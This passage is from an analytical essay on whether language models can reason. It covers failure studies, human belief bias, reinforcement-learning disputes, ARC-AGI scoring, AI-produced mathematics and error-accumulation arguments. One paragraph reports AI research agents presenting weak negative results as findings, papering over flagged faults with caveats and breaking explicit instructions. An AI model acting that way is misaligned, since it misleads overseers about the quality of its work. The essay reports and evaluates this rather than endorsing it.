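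- *Fundamental* failures are usually intrinsic to the design of language models and appear across many kinds of task.
- *Application-specific* limitations appear in particular areas, such as reasoning about other people's beliefs.
- *Robustness* issues are inconsistent results when the wording or presentation of a task changes slightly.

Only the first type could support premise 3. Song and colleagues include in this type weak working memory and difficulty suppressing habitual responses, switching between rules and reasoning abstractly. They cite some studies that attribute these weaknesses to attention being spread too thinly on complex tasks, and others that attribute them to training models to predict the next token. Some researchers also point out that models learn from text alone, without a body or goals in the physical world.

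Most of these proposed causes concern training. Developers can change the training objective, and reinforcement learning already adds another. The review's remedies include chain of thought, further training and new kinds of attention. If these remedies work, the failures are not the permanent kind that premise 3 requires. Song and colleagues use the word for failures that are widespread and deep-rooted, which is a weaker claim.

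The review also calls cognitive biases fundamental failures, including the tendency to favour information that fits earlier assumptions. It says that models learn biases from human writing, that human raters reinforce them in later training, and that the transformer's design, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, favours some positions in the text over others. Only the last cause comes from the architecture. People also have the biases that models learn from them, so those biases are a poor reason to say that models, unlike people, do not reason.

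Marcus writes that the review implicitly shows why language models "aren't the right answer", and discloses that Goodman worked with him at his first company. Song and colleagues are more careful, saying they do not aim to settle whether models reason as people do. A collection of failures cannot settle that question because it does not show how often models succeed on similar tasks.

Nobody appears to have run the review's full set of examples on the models of late 2026, but several are out of date. The review cites a 2023 study in which irrelevant information distracted models, but recent models largely ignore information that is clearly irrelevant. On reasoning about other people's beliefs, the review describes progress from GPT-3, which mostly failed, to o1-mini, which passes many standard tests but still makes mistakes when they are changed slightly. Failures that shrink from one generation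 to the next are weak evidence of a permanent barrier, although some of the others may persist.

### The same mistakes in people

The second step of the sceptical argument says that a reasoner would not fail on a trivially altered problem. Psychologists have known for decades that people do. Consider this argument:

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

Many people accept the argument because its conclusion is true, an error psychologists call belief bias. But the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and replacing "roses" with "cats" makes this obvious.

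In the selection task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4. When the cards instead show drinks and ages, and a rule with the same logic requires anyone drinking beer to be an adult, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child.

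In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave syllogisms and the Wason selection task to people and language models. People and models were both more likely to judge a syllogism valid if its conclusion was believable, and both did better on the selection task when the rule was realistic. Content made little difference on a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

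Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extend the comparison to everyday situations. They asked 142 people and 46 models to complete short stories by choosing the more likely of two endings. In one story, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder, but many people and models chose the wrong ending. People answered 71% of the questions correctly. They did worse on questions about compass directions when the landmark was a painting than when it was a city, although turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either.

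Carelessness does not seem to explain this. When 70 other people were again shown some of the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them. But Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions leave room for interpretation. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that this is relevant to the soup, just as a model may assume that five small kiwis matter. If such assumptions excuse people's mistakes, they also excuse those of the models.

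Studdiford and Lupyan also found that some neurons in language models respond to the structure of a situation and others to its particular content. Disturbing the content neurons did more to make the models' answers less like people's. They conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They use "pattern matching" to mean responding to the whole situation with knowledge at several levels of abstraction, which is much broader than recall.

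The conclusion about people is less secure than the one about models, because similar mistakes can have different causes and nobody intervened on human neurons. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers most resembled people's, also got only 61% right. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) scored well above people, but their patterns of answers were less human. Still, unless most people do not reason, the behavioural results are enough to show that a reasoner can fail on a trivial variation of a problem.

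### Mistakes that an explanation can correct

A sceptic can reply that people have the competence but fail to use it. Someone who chose the 4 in Wason's task will usually see her mistake when told that a consonant on the back of that card would not break the rule, and she will usually avoid it on the next set of cards. On this view, models fail because they lack the competence, so an explanation cannot help them.

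This is a better test than the original argument because it allows for error and depends on what happens next. Some of the Apple results favour the sceptic. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not stop them from failing. In the earlier study, Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt before a version with an irrelevant clause, and most of the drop in accuracy remained.

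But people do not always pass this test either. Studdiford and Lupyan mention Lupyan's earlier experiments, in which people who could correctly say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. The results from their own participants do not resolve the question, because repeating a question differs from explaining a rule. A fair comparison would give people and models the same explanation after a mistake, then new problems of the same form.

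Models also sometimes correct themselves. When a simulation showed o4-mini that its plan for the river had failed, it made a new one. A person can still remember an explanation a week later, while an ordinary chatbot has it only as long as the text is in its context. That limits lasting learning, but premise 2 is about what a model does with the material in its context.

The distinction between competence and performance can also excuse too much, because if a defender may attribute every failure to performance, no result could count against the models. The excuse is reasonable only when someone can name the obstacle and show that the failure disappears without it. Removing ambiguous clauses passes that test, subject to doubts about the filter, and so does letting GPT-4 count letters with a program. Running out of room does not excuse the failures at eight disks, because the models had room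 to spare. No reply has identified an obstacle that explains why models failed so early in an 11-move crossing.

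## What success on new problems shows

Defenders of language models argue from success instead of failure:

1. A problem was new to a model.
2. The model solved it.
3. So the model did more than recall.

Success is in one way better evidence than failure, because a model that succeeds without recall, luck or outside help has the ability, while a model that fails may have it and not use it. If premise 2 means that language models never reason in context, one well-documented success could refute it, provided that solving a problem by more than recall counts as reasoning. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether the problem was really new.

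### What "new" has to exclude

A problem is not new if the training text contained its answer, or the same problem with different names and numbers. Training on enough very similar problems also spoils the test, because the model can then interpolate between them. Human help spoils it too, whether a person puts the key idea in the prompt or builds it into the software around the model. A model can also find an answer by luck if it has enough attempts.

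Problems also differ in how new they are to a model. A sceptic can accept that models apply familiar procedures to new names, as in the Wikidata experiment, and still doubt that they can find a procedure for an unfamiliar kind of problem.

A system can do more than recall without reasoning. A program that tries every path through a maze will solve new mazes, yet few people would call it intelligent. A tester can tell such a program from a reasoner by counting the wrong paths it tries, and one of the tests below uses a similar measure.

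### How developers train reasoning models

Most of the successes come from reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one. The company started with the pretrained version of its V3 model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and, with equal weight, use of the required format for separating the reasoning from the answer, but it did not grade the reasoning itself.

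The training algorithm scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and all have the right format, so that format makes no difference. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, which gives

correct attempts: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

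wrong attempts: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the text of correct attempts more probable and the text of wrong ones less probable. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems, with more than five million attempts in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although this stage of training included no human examples of how to reason. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the company added further stages of training, some with written examples, to produce R1.

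If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces occasionally. This has led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates an ability to reason or makes an existing one reliable.

### New ability or better odds

If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

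1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 96% chance in 64.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

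An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises this to 80% on 90 of them but lowers it to zero on the other ten. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 on average and the trained model solves 72. With 64 attempts, the base model solves about 96 and the trained model solves 90. Yue and colleagues saw similar narrowing during training. In one run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. By their measure, distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did add something new, because it raised scores at both small and large *k*.

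The base model could have guessed some of its correct answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the base model had solved. At least one correct chain of thought appeared in five of the six clear cases on AIME, and in 24 of 25 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Programming showed the same pattern, even though a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of software tests.

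In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that pass@k still gives too much credit for right answers with bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct, using a small reasoning model as the judge. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

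Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a model's chains of thought are sound, that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Sound chains receive more than this on average and unsound ones less, so training makes sound chains more common. But the explanation assumes that the model already writes some sound chains, which is what Yue and colleagues claim. The two groups disagree mainly about the hardest problems, where Yue and colleagues rely on a few dozen solutions read by hand, and Wen and colleagues rely on a language model's judgements, only some of which they checked by hand.

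The dispute continued into 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can produce new ability, and *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) poses the question in its title. The two views may differ less than they seem to. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete about one attempt in a million. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it will complete 36%. The model could already get each step right some of the time before training, but it would not have produced the whole solution in any realistic number of attempts.

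Neither answer supports premise 2 much. Reasoning models can reason whether reinforcement learning created the ability or only made it reliable, and in the second case the base models could reason too. A thousand attempts could plausibly produce a correct three-digit answer by chance, but not a page of correct algebra. A sceptic would therefore struggle to dismiss one sound solution in a thousand attempts as an accident that the researchers picked out afterwards.

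### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

François Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the official test uses puzzles that developers never see. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ordinary language models did badly on these puzzles however large they became, and that the breakthrough came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

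The foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People needed about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 for the original puzzles. The best AI score was about 3% in May 2025, and by July 2026 the best verified score was 92.5%.

The foundation itself doubts that this is decisive evidence of reasoning about new problems. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the chains of thought that succeeded. After millions of these, a secret puzzle may closely resemble many in the training data even though nobody leaked it. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or not. As evidence, it cites a chain of thought in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in a grid by colour, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this colour code, but the prompt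 mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. This shows that Gemini had learned the format, but not how close its training puzzles came to the secret ones, so the 92.5% could reflect reasoning, extensive practice on similar puzzles, or both.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and cell selection. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. To make practice less useful, the designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones.

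To score a model on a level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person took by the number the model took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 moves and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. This penalises systems that try everything. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

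At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how the foundation ran the test.

### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the foundation's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, it preserved the hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condensed the record when it grew too long. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in per cent:

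| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

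Whether the Provider Adapter counts as outside help depends on what it supplies. Some harnesses contain human ideas about the games. Researchers built harnesses around a few public games, and one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The Provider Adapter manages memory and contains no strategy for any game. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier moves, so in that respect the adapter matches their situation more closely than the Standard harness does. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with it, but now reports both scores.

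The games matter for premise 2 because the model has to infer the rules from what happens when it acts, all of which is in its context. The rules are not in the prompt or, if the games are new, in the weights. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it was not trying everything. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next, in order. The 37-point gap between the best scores in the two harnesses also suggests that what the model retained from earlier turns helped.

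Outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. This explanation is weaker than it was for ARC-AGI-2 because the private games differ from the public ones, but six months is long enough to build many imitations. The run that scored 62.7% also cost $26,098, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while people received about $13 per game plus a small bonus. The high cost is evidence against Astra's efficiency, but not against the claim that it worked out the rules.

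ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It also notes that the games are deterministic, with fixed mechanics and goals, while the world is open-ended.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Another way to make sure that a problem is new is to choose a mathematical problem without a known answer. Competition problems have known answers, but they show how quickly expectations changed. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said that problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad were too hard for AI to solve in real time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an OpenAI model then solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language without running code or searching the internet.

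FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, goes beyond competition level. Its problems are unpublished and have definite answers that a program can check. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest group, was about 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in many of the problems and corrected the set between the two results. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and the funding became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on it. That is a reason to want independent tests, although it does not show that any model had seen the answers.

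Besides the open problem that one of its models solved in May 2026, OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that if removing any one link leaves a network connected, then some collection of loops in the network covers every link exactly twice.

AI does not routinely solve open problems. Epoch collected 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved two of them (3%) within a fixed budget, compared with 98% on Tier 4. But the low rate matters less than it would on a school test, because mathematicians had not solved these problems either, and two correct solutions are enough to show that a system can sometimes solve an open problem.

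### Hundreds of proofs and few readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release have not endorsed the findings.

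OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, it revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the share of main results with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable but some to contain possibly serious errors. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Other readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found the papers he looked at better at citing other people's work.

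A Lean check shows that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It does not show that the result is new or important, or that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the published paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

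There is also a dispute over whether the system had outside help with Navier-Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the accusation is true, the key step would not have been new to the system, even though the problem was still open, because a problem stays open until someone publishes the whole answer.

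OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, for any number of dimensions. Mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be. Finally, it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it, so outsiders can't yet assess that claim.

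Critics object that OpenAI chose what to publish. Sutherland wants to see the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of the more specialised questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself, which would make any success rate hard to interpret. These are serious objections to using the results to judge how good the model is. They matter less for premise 2, because choosing the best results can make a model look more reliable than it is but cannot make an invalid proof valid.

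Luck is unlikely to explain the correct proofs either. If a proof has a thousand steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it will produce an error-free proof about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that produces such proofs in a few hours must make very few mistakes or find and fix most of them. Either way, the process has to be sensitive to whether one step follows from another, which is much of what the content-general account requires.

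### Work that a program cannot grade

In all of these successes, a program can check the result, whether it is a programming solution, the state of a game or a proof in Lean, and developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in training. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge of the subject and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It says that people's reasoning, by contrast, is not bound by what they know about a subject. This contrast is too strong, since people also do better on Wason's card task when the rule is familiar. But the models' successes are concentrated where a program can check the answer, and a defender of language models should expect this concentration to weaken as training improves.

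Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work without such a check. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent, a language model that can run programs and work through many steps by itself. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

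The agents did all the programming without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar results.

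Some of these are failures of judgement or persistence, and a person can lack either and still reason well. Others are closer to premise 2. The reviewers complained that conclusions did not follow from the evidence, and the agents broke explicit instructions about the paper's length and how long to spend exploring. The instructions were in the prompt and the evidence came from the agents' own experiments, so the agents failed to use material they already had.

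The study is small. Its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with more papers and newer models. They did not ask human researchers from outside the two projects to answer the same questions in six days, so nobody knows how many competent people would also have received a 2.

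## What would make the limitation fundamental

Suppose language models lack some important kind of in-context reasoning. According to Premise 3, this lack follows from what language models are, so more data, training, computation or tools cannot remove it. A weakness can be severe and appear in every available model without being fundamental in this sense. Whether it is fundamental depends on what causes it, what change would remove the cause, and whether the changed system would still be a language model.

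| Source of the limit | Example | What would remove it | Still a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Reasoning requires beliefs that the reasoner can answer for | Only a different definition | The question does not arise |
| Architecture | A forward pass has a fixed number of layers | Written steps, or running the same layers repeatedly | Yes |
| Training objective | A lucky shortcut predicts the next token as well as a sound inference does | Rewards for solving problems, added to pretraining or replacing it | Yes if added, doubtful if they replace it |
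| Available data | Most texts give conclusions without the working | Texts with the working, or records of a model's own attempts | Yes |
| Present practice | A model gets one attempt and nobody checks it | Checking, voting, tools, stored notes | Yes, as part of a larger system |

A limit that comes from data or practice cannot support premise 3, which says that data and tools make no difference. If a limit holds by definition, it is permanent only because of how someone has chosen to define "reasoning". The clearest architectural limit, the fixed depth of a forward pass, stops mattering for most problems once a model can write out its steps. Arguments for premise 3 therefore tend to rely on the training objective or on a mathematical obstacle that no training could overcome.

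The table uses "language model" for a neural network trained to predict the next token of text, usually with further training afterwards. With a different definition, either side could make its view of premise 3 impossible to refute, the sceptic by excluding any system that turns out to reason and the defender by including anything that produces text.

### Trained to predict the next token

A common argument for premise 3 is that developers train language models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, and predicting is not reasoning. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores later training that optimises models for other things, such as following instructions. It also assumes that the objective that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. Eyes evolved because they helped animals reproduce, but that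 does not fully explain how eyes work.

Wu's small network was trained only to produce the right digit, yet it learned to follow chains of links, although it also kept a shortcut. A network can therefore learn to reason under this objective, but the objective doesn't guarantee that it will.

Millière and Buckner accept that some limits can be known before training, such as those proved for a given architecture using complexity theory. For most abilities, though, researchers have to examine the trained model to find out whether it has them. Some critics object to calling such abilities "emergent", because people can often trace them to the training data afterwards. A model trained on thousands of chess games, for example, will unsurprisingly produce plausible moves. Tracing an ability to the training data makes it less mysterious but does not show that the model lacks it.

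A better argument is that the training objective does too little to make a network learn to reason. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) imagine a model trained on sums such as "5 + 3 = 8". It can reduce its error by learning that "=" tends to follow a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. Most text on the internet also gives results without the steps that led to them. Han and colleagues suspect that pretraining on such text leaves a model in a local minimum, a state that small adjustments cannot improve even though better states exist, and that later reinforcement learning cannot easily get it out. They propose training models by reward from the start.

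Their inspiration is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved through reinforcement learning, but its successor AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, played better. Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small board. The program trained only by reward won every game against one that imitated a hundred top players. When the imitator was also trained with reinforcement learning, the reward-only program won 66% or 92% of games, depending on how closely the imitator had to stick to its original style of play. Developers usually impose such a constraint on language models too, because without it the models can start producing gibberish that happens to earn rewards. Han and colleagues accept that without the constraint, both Go programs could eventually reach the same level.

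They also trained a small language model to pick out which of several vectors is at right angles to a given one. When trained with rewards alone, it answered 93% of new questions correctly. When trained first on questions paired with answers and then with rewards, it answered 100% of the training questions correctly but 80% of new ones. It had learned to state the answer immediately, so during the reward stage it never wrote the steps that would have helped.

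This is decent evidence against drilling a model on bare answers. It is weaker evidence against pretraining on text, because the successful version also started from a model pretrained to predict tokens. Han and colleagues used the pretrained model as a stand-in because nobody knows how to train a language model from scratch by reward. Random strings of words almost never solve a problem, so an untrained model would earn almost no reward. They suggest starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, then transferring what the network learns to ordinary language. They admit that the artificial tasks might be too narrow to transfer.

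If they were right that reasoning requires reward from the start, this would be the best case for premise 3. The limit would come from next-token prediction itself, and a network never trained on it would arguably not be a language model, even with the same layers and attention. But they argue for something weaker, that pretrained models reason in a fragile way that does not transfer well. They tested this by asking models to write simple programs in two deliberately strange programming languages, with the rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in one and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1 did much better than the rest in the harder language, yet sorted a list of five items correctly only 1% of the time.

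Those models date from 2024. Their successors, pretrained on text and then trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, have produced proofs that a computer can check. A different kind of training might have produced something better still. But even if this approach has reached a local minimum, a system that can prove new theorems is hard to describe as lacking reasoning.

### Errors that accumulate

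Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more mathematical argument. In the slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposes that each token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking it outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If each step has a 1% chance of error, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. LeCun concludes that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

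The formula applies equally to a clerk who gets 99% of entries right and never checks any of them. Clerks manage long ledgers because they check their entries and can correct the wrong ones later, but the formula assumes that every mistake is final. When a model writes a chain of thought, a wrong step followed by "wait, that's not right" can still lead to the correct answer, so *e* should count only the mistakes that the model never repairs. If it repaired nine out of ten, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and a chain of 1,000 steps would succeed about as often as a chain of 100 did before.

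The formula also assumes that every token has the same chance of being wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text. The rest include tokens like the second half of a common phrase. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token text each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others have none, the whole text is correct 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the number of risky tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which would make long answers even more likely to be correct. But their account combines other people's results, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all its quantities together on one test.

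Even if every step is equally risky, repetition helps. Suppose that a model attempts each step three times and software takes the majority answer. With independent errors, the majority is right with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and 1,000 such steps succeed about 74% of the time. With five attempts per step the figure is 99%. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), which proves a version of the accumulation argument under idealised assumptions, similarly finds that breaking a long run into segments with a fresh start for each one keeps the errors from building up.

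The same arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success, *s*, if it gets each step right with probability *p*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With the same chance of success, a model that is 99.9% accurate can complete 693 steps, and one that is 99.99% accurate can complete 6,931. The last two models would score almost the same on a short test.

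Sinha and colleagues then tested models in practice. Their prompt listed many five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts from training. Most of the ordinary models they tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth even the best of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, had at most a 50% chance of still having the right total.

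Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the constant error rate in LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but mistakes in the record still made them less accurate. This is a real drawback of training on next-token prediction, since the most likely continuation of a page full of mistakes may well be another mistake.

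Qwen reasoning models, which wrote a chain of thought at each turn, did not have this problem. They were about as accurate after a record of entirely wrong totals as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the current problem rather than simply continue the text. The software also deleted their earlier chains of thought, which may have helped, because removing the history helped ordinary models too. Either way, changing how models were trained or used removed an effect that larger ordinary models still showed.

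Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once, each standing for a number to add. Answering directly, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With a chain of thought, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, with at least 80% of answers correct. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Adding a list is a relatively easy test because a network can add parts of it in parallel. Sinha and colleagues present their results as findings about the models of 2025, not transformers in general.

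They also argue that these are failures of execution, which critics have mistaken for an inability to reason. That seems half right. Looking up a number and adding it to a total is a simple case of reasoning from the context, so a model that gets it wrong has reasoned badly at that step. But a model that gets the first hundred steps right and the next one wrong does not lack the ability to do such steps.

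### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle on which Apple's researchers had seen reasoning models' performance collapse at around eight disks. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training.

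The system gives every move to a separate call of the model. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Software collects replies until one answer has appeared three more times than any other, then passes the new position to the next call. It throws away any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. In trials, replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand, apparently because the model's reasoning had gone wrong in the long replies and it kept generating text.

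If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to a single alternative, the correct move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the required lead. For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error, and a lead of four gives 99%. GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than that, so three was enough. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle many times longer needs only slightly more voting per move.

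It matters that the votes come after every move. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority over several outputs hardly increased the length of the tasks their models could do. Meyerson and colleagues explain that voting on long stretches is inefficient because two replies are less likely to agree on every decision as the number of decisions grows, and the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially.

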